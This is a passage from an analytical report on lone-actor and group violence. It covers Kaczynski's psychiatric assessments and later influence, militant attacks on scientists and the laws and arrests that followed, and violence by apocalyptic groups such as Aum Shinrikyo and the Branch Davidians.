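The court unsealed Johnson's 47-page report that September. It drew on interviews with Kaczynski in jail and on his writings since the 1960s, and it includes his account of a day in 1966 that he considered a turning point. He went to see a psychiatrist about his wish to become a woman, but lost his nerve and left without mentioning it. The Seattle Times' *Kaczynski Wanted Sex Change* (1998) reports that he came away full of hatred. He wrote that he had stopped caring about consequences and felt for the first time that he could kill someone.

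This episode suggests that Kaczynski's readiness to kill was personal at first, because it came almost three years before his earliest known writings against technology. News reports treated it as the origin of the bombings, but it does not explain why he planted his first bomb only in 1978, twelve years later. The evidence for it is also his own account of his feelings, which may be unreliable because people who look for a turning point in their lives tend to find one.

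Other experts disagreed about the diagnosis, and some of them had never met Kaczynski. In December 1998, Psychiatric News reported the opinion of a psychiatrist named Halleck, who worried about the ethics of assessing somebody he had not examined but thought Kaczynski's writings were revealing enough to allow it. He described Kaczynski as brilliant and isolated, with antisocial tendencies and a pathological need for privacy, and considered paranoid schizophrenia one of several possible diagnoses.

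Mello found the evidence for schizophrenia "surprisingly flimsy" unless one counts radical politics, a willingness to kill for them and a reclusive life as symptoms. He had corresponded with Kaczynski at length but was a lawyer, not a clinician. Fleming sees little evidence of psychosis but accepts that Kaczynski was ill in some way, since Kaczynski sought help for depression, anxiety and insomnia several times between 1988 and 1993. By contrast, the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, stated on the day of the plea agreement that untreated mental illness had directly caused the crimes (NAMI 1998).

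Almost everyone involved had a reason to want Kaczynski judged either mentally ill or sane. A diagnosis could save him from execution, so his lawyers needed one and prosecutors contested it. Kaczynski had reason to resist a diagnosis, because readers would not take a madman's manifesto seriously. Patients with schizophrenia often do not believe they are ill, which psychiatrists call lack of insight. A psychiatrist could therefore read his denials as a symptom, but a healthy man would also have denied being ill. *Competency to Stand Trial and Defendants Who Lack Insight*, an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, uses his case to discuss this problem and takes no position on his diagnosis.

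### What the diaries say about revenge

Prosecutors instead portrayed Kaczynski as sane, cruel and vengeful, and his ideology as a cover. Their best evidence was a diary entry from April 1971 in which he called his motive "simply personal revenge" and denied that he was acting for the good of humanity. In another entry he wrote that he intended to start killing people and that the press was "bound to make me out to be a sickie", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kaczynski Wrote of Plans to Kill, U.S. Says* (1997). The government's psychiatrist offered that entry as proof that he was not mentally ill, but it proves only that he knew how other people would see him.

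The rest of the 1971 entry changes its meaning. Fleming points out that Kaczynski also wrote that he wanted revenge on "the whole scientific and bureaucratic establishment" for threatening freedom, and predicted that people would deny this motive. He also believed that everyone who takes great risks for a cause has a personal reason, whether or not they admit it. So in his view, calling his motive personal did not make it less political. This fits the theory that lone attackers combine personal and political grievances.

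Fleming argues that psychology may explain why Kaczynski became violent but cannot explain his targets, since he attacked scientists and executives instead of people he had personal grudges against. This is mostly convincing, but some of the targets were connected to his life. He left two bombs at Berkeley, where he had taught, and mailed one to a professor at the University of Michigan, where he had earned his doctorate. He may have resented these places or simply known them. They are a small part of the campaign, and nothing similar connects him to Mosser or Murray. Kaczynski's theory therefore remains the best explanation for the range of targets, though it may not explain every choice.

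### How publication led to his arrest

In 1995 Kaczynski sent the manifesto to *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* under the name "FC" and threatened more killings unless they printed it. According to Moen, the FBI advised the papers to publish it in the hope that a reader would recognise the author. The papers published it jointly on 19 September.

Kaczynski's younger brother, David, and David's wife, Linda Patrik, recognised the ideas and phrasing. David had been reading such arguments in Kaczynski's letters for years. In December 1985, for example, Kaczynski speculated that humans, as former hunters, might have a "killer instinct". The family went to the authorities, who arrested Kaczynski at his cabin in April 1996. David then campaigned to save him from the death penalty. Mello believes that the bombings would have continued if David had not come forward.

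David knew his brother's views on technology, but Kaczynski seems to have told nobody about the bombs. Those views became evidence only when they matched a manifesto whose author was known to have killed people.

That makes publication a poor general precedent, even though it worked. It depended on at least four conditions:

- The police did not know who the attacker was, and he was still active.
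- He had written enough, and in a distinctive enough way, for someone to recognise him.
- Someone close to him knew his ideas well and had old letters to compare.
- That person was willing to turn him in.

Today's attackers rarely meet the first condition. Many post their manifestos themselves just before they strike, and the police usually identify them within hours. Printing the manifesto then doesn't help the investigation, but it still gives the attacker the publicity he wanted.

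Publication also did more harm than was apparent at first. Two leading newspapers had shown that a man could get 35,000 words into print by killing people. Mello thought in 2000 that this had gained Kaczynski little, because few people had read the manifesto and fewer remembered it. Barnett (2015), in *20 Years Later*, was more worried, since the internet had by then carried the text to a much wider extremist audience. By 2024 it existed in more than a dozen languages. The newspapers' decision doesn't fully explain this spread, because Kaczynski would have been notorious anyway and the text might have come out after his arrest. The decision was defensible because the alternative in 1995 was to leave an active killer free, but an editor who receives a similar demand should first ask whether publication is likely to identify the sender and whether an excerpt would be enough.

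### An author for incompatible causes

Some anarchists were the first to support Kaczynski. John Zerzan, an American who wants to abandon civilisation, became one of his closest confidants, although he objected that mail bombs could easily kill children and postal workers. They fell out over whether racism and sexism mattered as much as technology. Other anarchists never accepted Kaczynski. Fulano, in *The Unabomber and the Future of Industrial Society* (published in the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* in 1996), rejected his demand for a single overriding goal as mechanistic, much like the system it opposed.

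The far right has used the manifesto for purposes other than opposing technology. Its first pages attack "leftists" as people who hide a frustrated need for power behind concern for others. *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism* (2022), published by ICCT, a counter-terrorism institute in The Hague, notes that the Buffalo gunman quoted Kaczynski in his own manifesto. A University of Oslo summary of the article says that he copied the attacks on leftists and that Anders Breivik plagiarised Kaczynski's manifesto in 2011. Neither man attacked technology, so quoting Kaczynski is weak evidence that an attacker shares Kaczynski's main belief.

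Kaczynski disliked these admirers. In a 2020 essay he called eco-fascism "an aberrant branch of leftism", because he thought its obsession with race distracted people from technology. But he had little influence over how they read him. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* attributes much of the exchange of ideas between these hostile camps to figures like him. The Mexican network Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, which began sending bombs to scientists in 2011, followed him more closely in its choice of targets.

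Towards the end of his life, Kaczynski also gained a large audience with no connection to any militant group. According to al-Gharbi, interest in him revived after the 2008 financial crisis and spread across the political spectrum, and new converts called themselves "Ted-pilled". He died in prison in June 2023, aged 81. That month the New Statesman (2023) described his followers on the American online right as typically men who believe in meritocracy but resent their own low status, though its writer saw no reason to worry yet.

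On 3 April 2026, police in Rome arrested a man in his mid-twenties whom they accuse of preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. Lubrano reports that the man ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, with more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to spread instructions for making weapons and encourage attacks on major institutions. According to Particle.news' *Italy Detains Teramo Man Accused of Posting Bomb and 3D‑Printed Gun Guides*, investigators say that his guides named data centres and large American investment firms as targets, and that they seized manifestos praising Kaczynski.

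The reported charges are training for terrorism and glorifying terrorist crimes, so prosecutors may be more concerned with what he taught others than with an attack of his own. No court has convicted him. Many of the account's 200,000 followers probably came for its pictures and jokes about escaping modern life, and it is unclear how many saw the instructions. Still, the accused man could reach a large audience whenever he liked, while Kaczynski had to threaten more killings to get two newspapers to publish his writing once.

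## What happened when scientists and laboratories were attacked?

Attacks on scientists frightened many researchers and drove at least one out of a successful research programme, but there is little sign that they held back whole fields. In the United States, they injured very few people. Groups and loose networks carried out most of the attacks, so these cases are better evidence of how scientists and governments respond to violence than of how lone actors behave.

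### Animal-rights campaigns against researchers

Militants in Britain have used violence in the name of animal rights since the early 1970s, according to *Militant Animal Rights Activity* (Monaghan and da Silva, 2023). The first U.S. incidents documented in the government's *Report to Congress* date from about 1977. The militants wanted to end experiments on animals altogether. Many acted as the Animal Liberation Front (ALF), a name that any small cell could use to claim an attack.

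In 1999 British activists founded Stop Huntingdon Animal Cruelty (SHAC) to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, then the world's largest contractor for animal experiments. Some demonstrated and wrote letters, while others made threats, damaged property and set fires. Activists also pressured companies that supplied, financed or invested in Huntingdon. A supplier loses little by dropping one customer, so it may give in long before the laboratory would. *The Criminal Conduct of Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, 2010) recounts that Stephens Inc., an American investment firm, sold its Huntingdon stock after activists harassed its employees. But the campaign ended in 2014 without closing Huntingdon.

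Militants targeted individual scientists at the University of California. Roberto Peccei, an official at the university's Los Angeles campus (UCLA), told the Daily Bruin (2006) that researchers had received threatening phone calls and protesters had gathered outside their homes. In June 2006, attackers tried to firebomb the home of Lynn Fairbanks, who studied primate behaviour. They left the device at a 70-year-old neighbour's door by mistake, and it failed to ignite, according to an FBI statement quoted in *Group claims it attempted bombing* (Erlandson, 2006).

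In June 2007, a group claimed to have put a firebomb under another UCLA researcher's car (Los Angeles Times, *Animal rights terrorism*). That October, attackers flooded the house of UCLA neuroscientist Edythe London, and four months later somebody tried to firebomb it. Nobody was home either time (Psychiatric News, *International Outcry Follows Attacks on Neuroscientist's Home*). In August 2008, a firebomb slightly injured David Feldheim, a UC Santa Cruz biologist who did research on mice (McMaster, 2008, *Firebombed Researcher Fears Animal-Rights Activists*).

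### The Earth Liberation Front

The Earth Liberation Front (ELF) had the same loose structure as the ALF and mostly burned property that it thought harmed the environment. *An Overview of Bombing and Arson Attacks* (Chermak, Freilich and colleagues, 2013) counted 239 arsons and bombings by the two groups in the United States between 1995 and 2010, about 131 of them by the ELF. Private homes, typically in new developments, made up 41 per cent of the ELF's targets, and car and truck dealerships another 24 per cent. Only about eight of its attacks hit universities or other research facilities, compared with about 30 of the ALF's 108.

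Plant genetics was one of the ELF's few scientific targets. On the last day of 1999, ELF members set fire to offices at Michigan State University over research on genetically modified crops. In May 2001 they burned the Center for Urban Horticulture at the University of Washington because they believed a researcher there, Toby Bradshaw, was genetically engineering poplar trees. The fire also damaged the work of colleagues trying to conserve rare plants, a cause the arsonists presumably supported.

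### How few people the attacks injured

*Terrorist and Non-Terrorist Criminal Attacks by Radical Environmental and Animal Rights Groups* (Carson, LaFree and Dugan, 2012) examined 1,069 criminal acts committed in the United States between 1970 and 2007. It found that the attackers overwhelmingly aimed to damage property rather than hurt people. According to a breakdown in Good Authority's *Ecoterrorism* (2014), 87 per cent of the acts were attacks on facilities and about 7 per cent were armed or unarmed assaults. Three acts were classed as "assassinations", a category that describes the type of attack, not whether anyone died.

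Carson's dissertation used an earlier version of the data with 1,056 incidents. Nine of them injured ten people in total. The only fatal incident was the shooting of Hyram Kitchen, dean of the University of Tennessee's veterinary school, in February 1990. A month earlier, animal-rights groups had reportedly threatened to kill one veterinary dean a month for a year. But prosecutors never charged anyone with the murder, so the data may include no deaths caused by these movements. The dataset cannot include Kaczynski, because he killed three people.

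Damage to property was much greater. Carson found a dollar figure for only 22 per cent of the damaging incidents, but those alone totalled about $194 million. One ELF fire at an unfinished apartment complex in San Diego accounted for $50 million of that.

The data have weaknesses. Carson could confirm only about 30 per cent of the incidents through an independent news source, and her largest source was a foundation that had lobbied for tougher laws against these activists. Activists also sometimes claimed attacks that never happened. But the low injury count is probably more reliable than the total number of incidents, because reporters are far more likely to miss graffiti than an injury to a scientist.

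In 2004 an FBI official called animal-rights extremism and "ecoterrorism" the bureau's highest priority in domestic terrorism investigations. That is hard to justify by casualties alone, and Carson argues that these groups were mainly an economic threat. But about 19 per cent of the incidents in her data targeted people, and some attackers avoided killing anyone only by luck. If the device meant for Fairbanks had worked, it could have killed a neighbour who had nothing to do with animal research.

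### Nanotechnology in Mexico and nuclear engineering in Genoa

Individualists Tending Towards the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials) was far more willing to hurt people. It began in 2011 by attacking nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. ITS feared that nanotechnology would contaminate the environment and that self-replicating machines would get out of control. More broadly, it opposed civilisation, which it blamed for environmental destruction.

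*Armed resistance* (Phillips, 2012) describes six packages that ITS sent in 2011. Five went to universities and one to Greenpeace Mexico, which ITS considered too soft on environmental issues. The packages wounded four people in one year, compared with ten in the 38 years covered by Carson's US data.

The worst attack was in August, at the Monterrey Institute of Technology's campus in Mexico City. ITS sent a package bomb to Armando Herrera Corral, who was a computer scientist but was targeted because he directed a centre for turning research into products. He asked a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López, to open it. The explosion pierced one of Aceves's lungs and left Herrera with burns and a burst eardrum. ITS then named five more researchers at the institute as possible targets. Its bomb in April had wounded a security guard. Even an attacker who carefully picks a scientist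 by name can injure whoever handles the post.

On 7 May 2012 two men on a motorbike shot Roberto Adinolfi in the leg in Genoa. He was chief executive of Ansaldo Nucleare, which builds nuclear power plants. The "Olga Cell", part of an Italian anarchist network, claimed the shooting in a letter that addressed Adinolfi as a "man of science" and accused him of bringing suffering into the world (Luiggi, in *Attacks on Nuclear and Nano Science*). The attackers may not have distinguished between research and the business built on it.

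A court convicted Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai in November 2013. Italy's highest court later upheld the convictions but reduced the sentences to about nine and a half years for Cospito and eight years and nine months for Gai, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Attentato Adinolfi, Cassazione conferma condanne ad Alfredo Cospito e Nicola Gai*.

### Did the attacks change the research?

The attackers' clearest success was with Dario Ringach, a UCLA neuroscientist who studied vision in macaque monkeys. *Researcher vows to stop using animals* (Erlandson, 2006) reports that in August 2006 he sent the ALF an email titled "You win" and promised to stop experimenting on animals. He gave up a funded and successful research programme after constant harassment, according to American Scientist's *Winners and Losers in the Animal Research Wars*. A bomb meant for Fairbanks had failed to go off a few weeks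 earlier, and that attack also influenced his decision.

Giving in did not protect his colleagues, since the attacks on London and Feldheim came after he had quit. It also gave the ALF a victory, which its press office announced.

Other scientists organised in response. Neurobiologists at UCLA defended Ringach in a public letter, Daily Bruin's *Discuss, don't threaten, research* (2006), and argued that his work might help develop visual prostheses. After the attacks on Edythe London, John Krystal, the editor of *Biological Psychiatry*, began planning a response with his editorial board. In Britain, a group called Pro-Test campaigned openly for animal research. The journalist Daniel Cressey thought it had shown that scientists could speak up safely (Speaking of Research's *Highlights from Nature's Q&A* (2011)).

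The best evidence of how many scientists gave in, as Ringach did, is a *Nature* poll of 980 biomedical scientists, reported in *Animal research* (Cressey, 2011). Of the 689 who worked with animals, 169 said that activists had negatively affected them or someone they knew. Only 26 of these, about 4 per cent of all the animal researchers, had changed the direction or practice of their research as a result. About twice as many, 54, had changed their work because of their own misgivings about using animals.

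The poll probably underestimates the effect. *Nature* invited about 20,000 biologists, and roughly one in twenty took part. Respondents were unlikely to include anyone whom activists had driven out of science, and the poll didn't count students who chose a different field from the start. Attacks may also have made researchers more guarded. Seventy-three per cent of respondents agreed that polarised views made it hard to voice a nuanced opinion, such as supporting most animal research but having reservations about some of it. Peaceful campaigning can also polarise a debate, so violence may account for only part of this difficulty.

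In Mexico, the number of students in nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012. Miguel Méndez Rojas, who coordinated a nanotechnology department in Puebla, told Phillips that researchers would not abandon decades of work. But the government had been promoting the field since 2002, and enrolment might have grown faster without the bombs.

Herrera left his post as director of the institute's technology park, and Aceves still had a piece of shrapnel near his heart a year later. At least ten campuses received bomb threats, and some universities began searching bags or spending up to 15 minutes checking visitors' identities. Arsonists had burned the laboratory of Beatriz Xoconostle Cázares, a biotechnologist, in September 2011, though Phillips does not attribute that fire to ITS. She said she was terrified.

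The bombings also undermined peaceful critics of nanotechnology. Silvia Ribeiro worked for ETC Group, a non-profit that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research because too few safety studies had been done. She condemned the attacks and complained that they were helping the technology by reducing the debate to a choice between nanotech and the bomb. Some researchers accused ETC of stoking fear by speculating about self-replicating robots. Nobody has measured whether the attacks changed public opinion, but they probably made it harder to discuss safety calmly.

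### What brought the campaigns to an end?

New laws, arrests and a loss of support are the main possible explanations for a decline in attacks. Researchers have tested the effect of laws most carefully. *Counterterrorism and Radical Eco-Groups* (Carson, 2014) examined 1,068 incidents to test whether attacks came further apart after Congress passed each of four laws. It measured the hazard of another attack, which is roughly the chance that the next attack happens on a given day if it has not happened yet.

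| Law | Hazard of any attack | Hazard of particular kinds of attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-Drug Abuse Act (1988), which had a clause against driving spikes into trees to stop logging | 11% lower | 15% lower for purely environmental attacks, but higher for animal-related, damaging and terrorist attacks |
| Animal Enterprise Protection Act (1992) | No significant change | No significant change |
| Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act (1996) | No significant change | No significant change |
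| Animal Enterprise Terrorism Act (2006) | 47% lower | 52% lower for purely animal-rights attacks, 42% lower for damaging attacks |

Much of the decline in incidents came before the 2006 law, although the biggest drop was in the attacks the law was meant to prevent. Incidents peaked at 159 in 2001 and were 82 per cent lower by 2007, but President Bush signed the law only in late November 2006. Carson's dissertation used a similar method, and its main control for changes over time was a single trend for the whole period. That trend pointed upward, so it could not account for a decline that began in 2001, and the model may have credited the law with some of that decline.

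Most of the attacks on University of California scientists described above also came after the law passed. After the Santa Cruz firebombing, the opinion article in the Los Angeles Times complained that the FBI had caught no one since then. The law may have deterred some people, but it did not stop the most dangerous attacks.

The 1988 result is also puzzling, because 28 of the 31 tree-spikings in Carson's data took place after the law against them. The increase in animal-related attacks could also mean that some activists changed targets. Safer-Lichtenstein (2017), in *An Explicit Consideration of Unintended Consequences from Counterterrorism Policy*, looked for such shifts and found none. He found instead that several government actions against terrorist attacks were followed by fewer offences of other kinds.

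Arrests probably did more to reduce attacks than the 2006 law. In December 2005 federal agents began arresting members of an ELF cell known as the "Family", which had carried out more than 20 attacks, including the fire at the University of Washington. Arsons and bombings by the two fronts fell sharply in 2006 and stayed fairly low. Chermak and colleagues suggest that quiet periods like this one may follow the arrest of a productive cell. Of the 59 convicted offenders they identified, seven accounted for 44 per cent of the links between offenders and offences, so a handful of arrests could plausibly reduce the national total.

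A broader study of the same movement, *A Comprehensive Application of Rational Choice Theory* (Carson, Dugan and Yang, 2019), also supports the view that enforcement worked. It found that incidents declined when the federal government made them riskier to commit, through measures that can include arrests, prosecutions and new laws.

Britain used ordinary criminal law, not its counter-terrorism powers, against animal-rights militants, according to *Not Quite Terrorism*. In 2009, for example, a court jailed seven of SHAC's organisers for conspiracy to blackmail. In the *Nature* poll, 38 per cent of the British scientists said activity against researchers had decreased over the previous five years, compared with 7 per cent of the Americans. Cressey reported a perception in Britain that tougher laws had helped. But only 66 British scientists answered, and few of them could see the whole trend.

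There is less evidence that the movements stopped because they lost support. Carson examined two shocking events and found that neither had reduced attacks. One was Kitchen's murder, and the other was a 1987 incident in which a spiked tree severely injured a mill worker, George Alexander. But a movement can reject a tactic even if some of its supporters keep using it. After Alexander's injury, some activists became less willing to defend tree-spiking, and Judi Bari, a leader of the radical environmental group Earth First!, later worked with loggers on a public campaign to renounce it.

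### Where a lone actor would differ

Only 5.3 per cent of the offenders in the study by Chermak and colleagues acted alone, while 79 per cent belonged to informal groups. These shares count repeat offenders once for each offence. Lone actors may be under-represented, because the police made an arrest in only about a third of the incidents and a person with no accomplices can be harder to find. But lone actors probably did not carry out most of the attacks.

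Nearly all the convicted offenders pleaded guilty, and some gave investigators leads to other members of their cells. A lone attacker, by contrast, has no accomplices to inform on him or for him to identify, so the police depend much more on relatives and acquaintances, as they did with Kaczynski.

The threat of punishment may also work less well against lone attackers. Many of the 25 activists Carson interviewed said they weighed both the legal consequences and the morality of breaking the law, but most were law-abiding and may not resemble arsonists. Still, someone who hopes to carry on a campaign for years has much more reason to fear prison than a lone attacker who expects to die, like the gunman at the CDC.

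Groups can also restrain their members. In *Religion, violence and radical environmentalism*, Taylor (1998) argues that the beliefs and social life of radical environmental groups made killing less likely. Bari's campaign is one example of how that could happen. A lone actor can ignore such pressure, or may never encounter it. But groups don't always restrain their members. ITS, for example, praised Kaczynski and sent bombs to scientists.

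ITS and the Genoa gunmen are also hard to classify as either lone actors or groups. Physics Today's *Nanotechnologists are targets of Unabomber copycat* (2011) raised the possibility that ITS was one person posing as a group. Gai told the court that he and Cospito had acted without the knowledge of any friend or comrade (Gai (2013), in *Declaration at the trial*). He had an obvious reason to protect others, but if he was telling the truth, the pair used a network's name without taking its orders. Researchers whose definition of lone actors includes pairs would then count them.

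A single attacker would also struggle to put a scientist under the kind of pressure Ringach faced, because keeping up phone calls and demonstrations at researchers' homes for months takes several people. But one person can still send a bomb, and Aceves's injuries would have been just as severe if ITS had had only one member.

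## When do apocalyptic beliefs lead to violence?

Most groups that expect the end of the world harm nobody. They pray, look for converts and wait. When a predicted date passes uneventfully, they may lose members, but people rarely die. A few groups have killed, and researchers know much more about those few than about the rest. In the violent cases, expecting the end seems to have mattered less than what believers thought they had to do about it and how their leaders and the authorities behaved.

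### What millenarianism is

Millenarianism is the belief that the present world will soon end and a transformed one will replace it. The name comes from the thousand-year kingdom in the Book of Revelation, but many millenarian movements are not Christian. Catherine Wessinger, a scholar of religion at Loyola University New Orleans, defines it in *Why Study Millennialism Today?* (2024) as belief in an imminent transition to a collective salvation, on earth or in heaven, which a superhuman agent brings about with or without human help. The reference entry *Millenarianism* calls her definition influential. A person who expects a disaster with nobody saved and no better world afterwards is not a millenarian under this definition.

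Wessinger distinguishes two forms of millenarianism. Followers of *catastrophic* millenarianism believe humanity is so corrupt that the old world has to perish before the new one can begin. Followers of *progressive* millenarianism believe people can build the perfect society themselves by following a divine or superhuman plan. She first assumed that the progressive form would be peaceful, but changed her mind when other scholars argued that Nazism, the Khmer Rouge and Mao's Great Leap Forward, during which about thirty million people starved, were also progressive movements. In her view, violent movements of both forms share a radical dualism that divides people into "us" and an evil "them".

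Believers may also think they can prevent the catastrophe, a belief Wessinger calls *avertive apocalypticism*. Some groups try to prevent it by chanting or saying the rosary. But she also applies the term to the Nazis, who believed that Jews would destroy the Germans unless the Germans killed them first. Whether this kind of belief leads to violence may depend on what people think will prevent the disaster.

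Wessinger also sorts groups by how they came to be involved in violence:

- An *assaulted* group suffers an attack by police, soldiers or civilians who consider it dangerous.
- A *fragile* group turns violent because internal problems and outside opposition together threaten the goal its members care about most.
- A *revolutionary* group believes it has to overthrow the existing order by force.

The types describe a group at the moment violence occurs, and a group can move from one to another.

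### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began in 1984 as a Japanese yoga and meditation group with about fifteen followers. Its founder, a partly blind former seller of herbal medicines, later took the name Shoko Asahara and claimed to be a Buddha whose predictions could not be wrong. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) describes how his doctrine became more pessimistic. In 1987 he predicted a nuclear war between 1999 and 2003, but said Aum could prevent it by opening centres around the world and gaining 30,000 renunciants, members who gave up their families and property to live in its communes. At this stage, the communes were meant to begin a perfect society.

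While ill in 1988, Asahara read the Book of Revelation and came to identify with its suffering saviour. By 1990 he no longer expected to prevent a war, and Aum's communes had become places to shelter from it. That year he told about 1,000 followers on a remote island that not everyone could be saved and that Aum would concentrate on saving its own members.

Asahara had suffered several setbacks by then. Officials at first refused to register Aum as a religion after parents complained about losing their children to it, and a newspaper ran a hostile seven-part series. In 1990 Aum put up 25 candidates for parliament, and all of them lost. Asahara got 1,783 votes, and his followers' campaign songs and masks of his face made Aum a national joke. Recruitment also fell far short of his target, with only 1,247 renunciants in Japan by 1995. As the target became harder to reach, Asahara moved the predicted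 date of the war up to 1999, then 1997, and finally 1995.

The killing started before Aum's humiliation in the election, so the humiliation can't be what first made the group violent. In 1988 a follower named Terayuki Majima died while others were immersing him in cold water to purify him. Aum was applying for registration and kept the death secret. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, wanted to leave and might have told the police, so members strangled him in February 1989. That November, members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer for the families, along with his wife and baby son. Sakamoto had been about to reveal that Aum had lied about a scientific test of Asahara's blood.

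Ian Reader, a scholar of Japanese religion whom Wessinger draws on, argues that these secrets made Aum's leaders especially afraid of any investigation. Aum kept killing people inside and outside the group. Members confined and drugged people who tried to leave, and in 1994 Asahara made a former member choose between strangling his companion and dying himself. Japanese police later concluded that Aum had killed 31 people between October 1988 and March 1995.

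In June 1994 Aum members released nerve gas in Matsumoto to try to kill three judges who were about to rule on a lawsuit involving the group. On 20 March 1995 they released it on subway trains in Tokyo, killing at least twelve people and injuring more than 5,000.

The Canadian Security Intelligence Service's *Doomsday Religious Movements* (2002) attributes the subway attack to Aum's hope of starting a world war and so fulfilling the prophecy. Wessinger (1998), in an earlier version of *How the Millennium Comes Violently*, says the immediate aim was to prevent a large police raid, which took place two days later anyway. Both can be true, because the raid explains the timing, while the doctrine helps explain why Aum had such a weapon and why its members thought they could use it on commuters. Wessinger classifies Aum as a fragile group, though one with revolutionary plans, because most of its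 violence protected Asahara's credibility.

### Waco and the Solar Temple

The Branch Davidians, a Christian group living near Waco, Texas, also expected a final war. Their leader, David Koresh, bought and sold guns and kept some for defence. But he taught that God would begin the war, and he had cooperated with earlier investigations. On 28 February 1993, federal agents raided the group's home to arrest him and search for illegally converted weapons. Four agents and six Davidians died, and the FBI then besieged the building for 51 days.

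The authorities' conduct helps explain what followed. In the first 24 days, negotiators persuaded 14 adults to leave and persuaded the group to send out 21 children. But when adults came out, the FBI's tactical team put more pressure on those who remained, for example by cutting off the electricity or playing loud noise at night. This gave the others a reason to stay and made the agents look like the enemy in Koresh's prophecies.

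On 14 April Koresh wrote that he would surrender once he had finished a commentary on Revelation. According to Wessinger, FBI agents did not mention this promise when the attorney general asked whether there was any reason to wait. On 19 April the FBI used armoured vehicles to pump tear gas into the building. Fires broke out about six hours later, and 76 people died, 22 of them children aged 13 or younger.

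Wessinger considers the Davidians an assaulted group for nearly the whole siege. She thinks they may have become a fragile one in the last minutes, when Koresh perhaps decided that God wanted the deaths by fire that an earlier leader had foretold. Her account of his thinking is a guess, and she cannot show that he would have kept his promise, although a survivor did carry out a disk with the first part of the commentary. The FBI was facing an armed group that had just killed four federal agents.

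Three years later the FBI surrounded the Montana Freemen, an armed group who wanted to overthrow the federal government and replace it with republics under biblical law. This time it kept the pressure low and consulted scholars of religion, including Wessinger. It offered terms that let the Freemen continue their fight in court, and they gave themselves up after 81 days with nobody killed. Wessinger credits this approach, but she isn't a neutral judge of it because she advised the FBI. The sieges also differed in that the Freemen had no prophet and their standoff hadn't begun with a gun battle.

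The Order of the Solar Temple, an esoteric group active in Switzerland, France and Quebec, faced pressure mostly from inside. Members believed that their true home was on another planet. In October 1994 police found 53 members and former members dead in Switzerland and Quebec. Some had killed themselves, and others had been murdered. The leader, Joseph Di Mambro, had been seriously ill, and former members were demanding their money back. His son had revealed that the spiritual "Masters" who appeared at ceremonies were a technical trick, and the twelve-year-old daughter he presented as a messiah was rebelling. Critics and police had also taken an interest in the group, but it had faced nothing like the siege at Waco.

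After Di Mambro's death, sixteen more members died in France in December 1995 and five in Quebec in March 1997. Wessinger assumes that these deaths imitated the first ones.

### Testing the proposed conditions

Scholars have proposed many conditions that make violence more likely, and five of them come up repeatedly.

| Condition | Aum Shinrikyo | Branch Davidians | Solar Temple |
|---|---|---|---|
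| A duty to act | Yes, to save the elect and destroy enemies | Only to fight once God's war had begun | Yes, to leave the earth |
| A closed group | Yes, in communes cut off from families | Partly; members had outside jobs until the siege | Partly; it had given up seeking converts |
| A leader under pressure | Yes, from failed goals and lawsuits | Yes, but the siege seemed to prove him right | Yes in 1994, but he was dead before the later deaths |
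| A perceived persecutor | Yes, partly real and partly imaginary | Yes, armed federal agents | Yes, though the opposition was mild |
| Costly exit | Extreme; leavers risked death | High, but 14 adults left during the siege | High; members had given up money and rearranged marriages |

Feeling persecuted is the only condition that all three cases clearly meet, but it is a poor warning sign because the Freemen felt persecuted too. Persecution can even make a group more stable. At Waco, the raid seemed to confirm Koresh's prophecies, so his followers had no reason to despair and kept trying to convert the negotiators. Wessinger therefore thinks a group is dangerous when it feels both that it is persecuted and that its goal is slipping away. This fits Aum and the Solar Temple well, but it fits Waco only if her guess about the final minutes is right.

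Belief in a duty to act seems the most informative of the five, because it distinguishes groups that wait for God to act from groups that think they must act themselves. But the Freemen believed they should fight the government and still surrendered.

The other conditions have clear exceptions. Heaven's Gate, an American group whose members expected a spacecraft to collect them, encouraged doubters to leave and gave them money to do so, yet 39 members killed themselves in 1997. Nobody was forcing them to stay, though leaving may have been hard for those with no friends or family outside the group. The Solar Temple's later deaths show that followers can act without a living leader. Outsiders also sometimes cause a group's isolation, as when the FBI cut the Davidians' telephone lines.

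### The missing peaceful groups

These comparisons have a basic flaw because nearly all the groups in them were violent. As with the traits of lone actors, a charismatic leader or a belief in conspiracies means little as a warning sign unless we know how many peaceful groups share it, and nobody has counted them. Peaceful groups attract few reporters and no police inquiries, and many dissolve before anyone studies them.

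Wessinger lists thirteen traits that worry her and four that reassure her, such as openness to outside questions. She warns in capital letters that having many of the worrying traits does not predict violence. Her book also covers Chen Tao, a Taiwanese group that moved to Texas and whose leader's prophecy for 1998 failed. Its members expected a catastrophe and believed in reincarnation, a combination she finds worrying when a group also feels persecuted, but they hurt nobody. Two peaceful cases are too few to measure how much any trait raises the risk.

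Hindsight also affects which groups researchers label fragile. Almost any group has money troubles, quarrels and critics, but researchers treat these as evidence that its goal was in danger only if it kills. In a fair test, they would rate groups in advance and then see which became violent, but violence is so rare that this might take decades.

### What happens when a prophecy fails

Violence seems an obvious risk when an apocalyptic prediction fails. For decades the standard account of what believers do next came from *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers joined a small group around Dorothy Martin, who lived in the Chicago area. She said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers.

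No flood or saucers came. According to the book, the committed members kept their faith and began eagerly looking for converts, although they had previously avoided publicity. The book helped establish the theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict with each other or with the facts, and try to reduce that discomfort. The members supposedly did so by persuading others. If that were the usual response, a failed prophecy would tend to make believers more committed.

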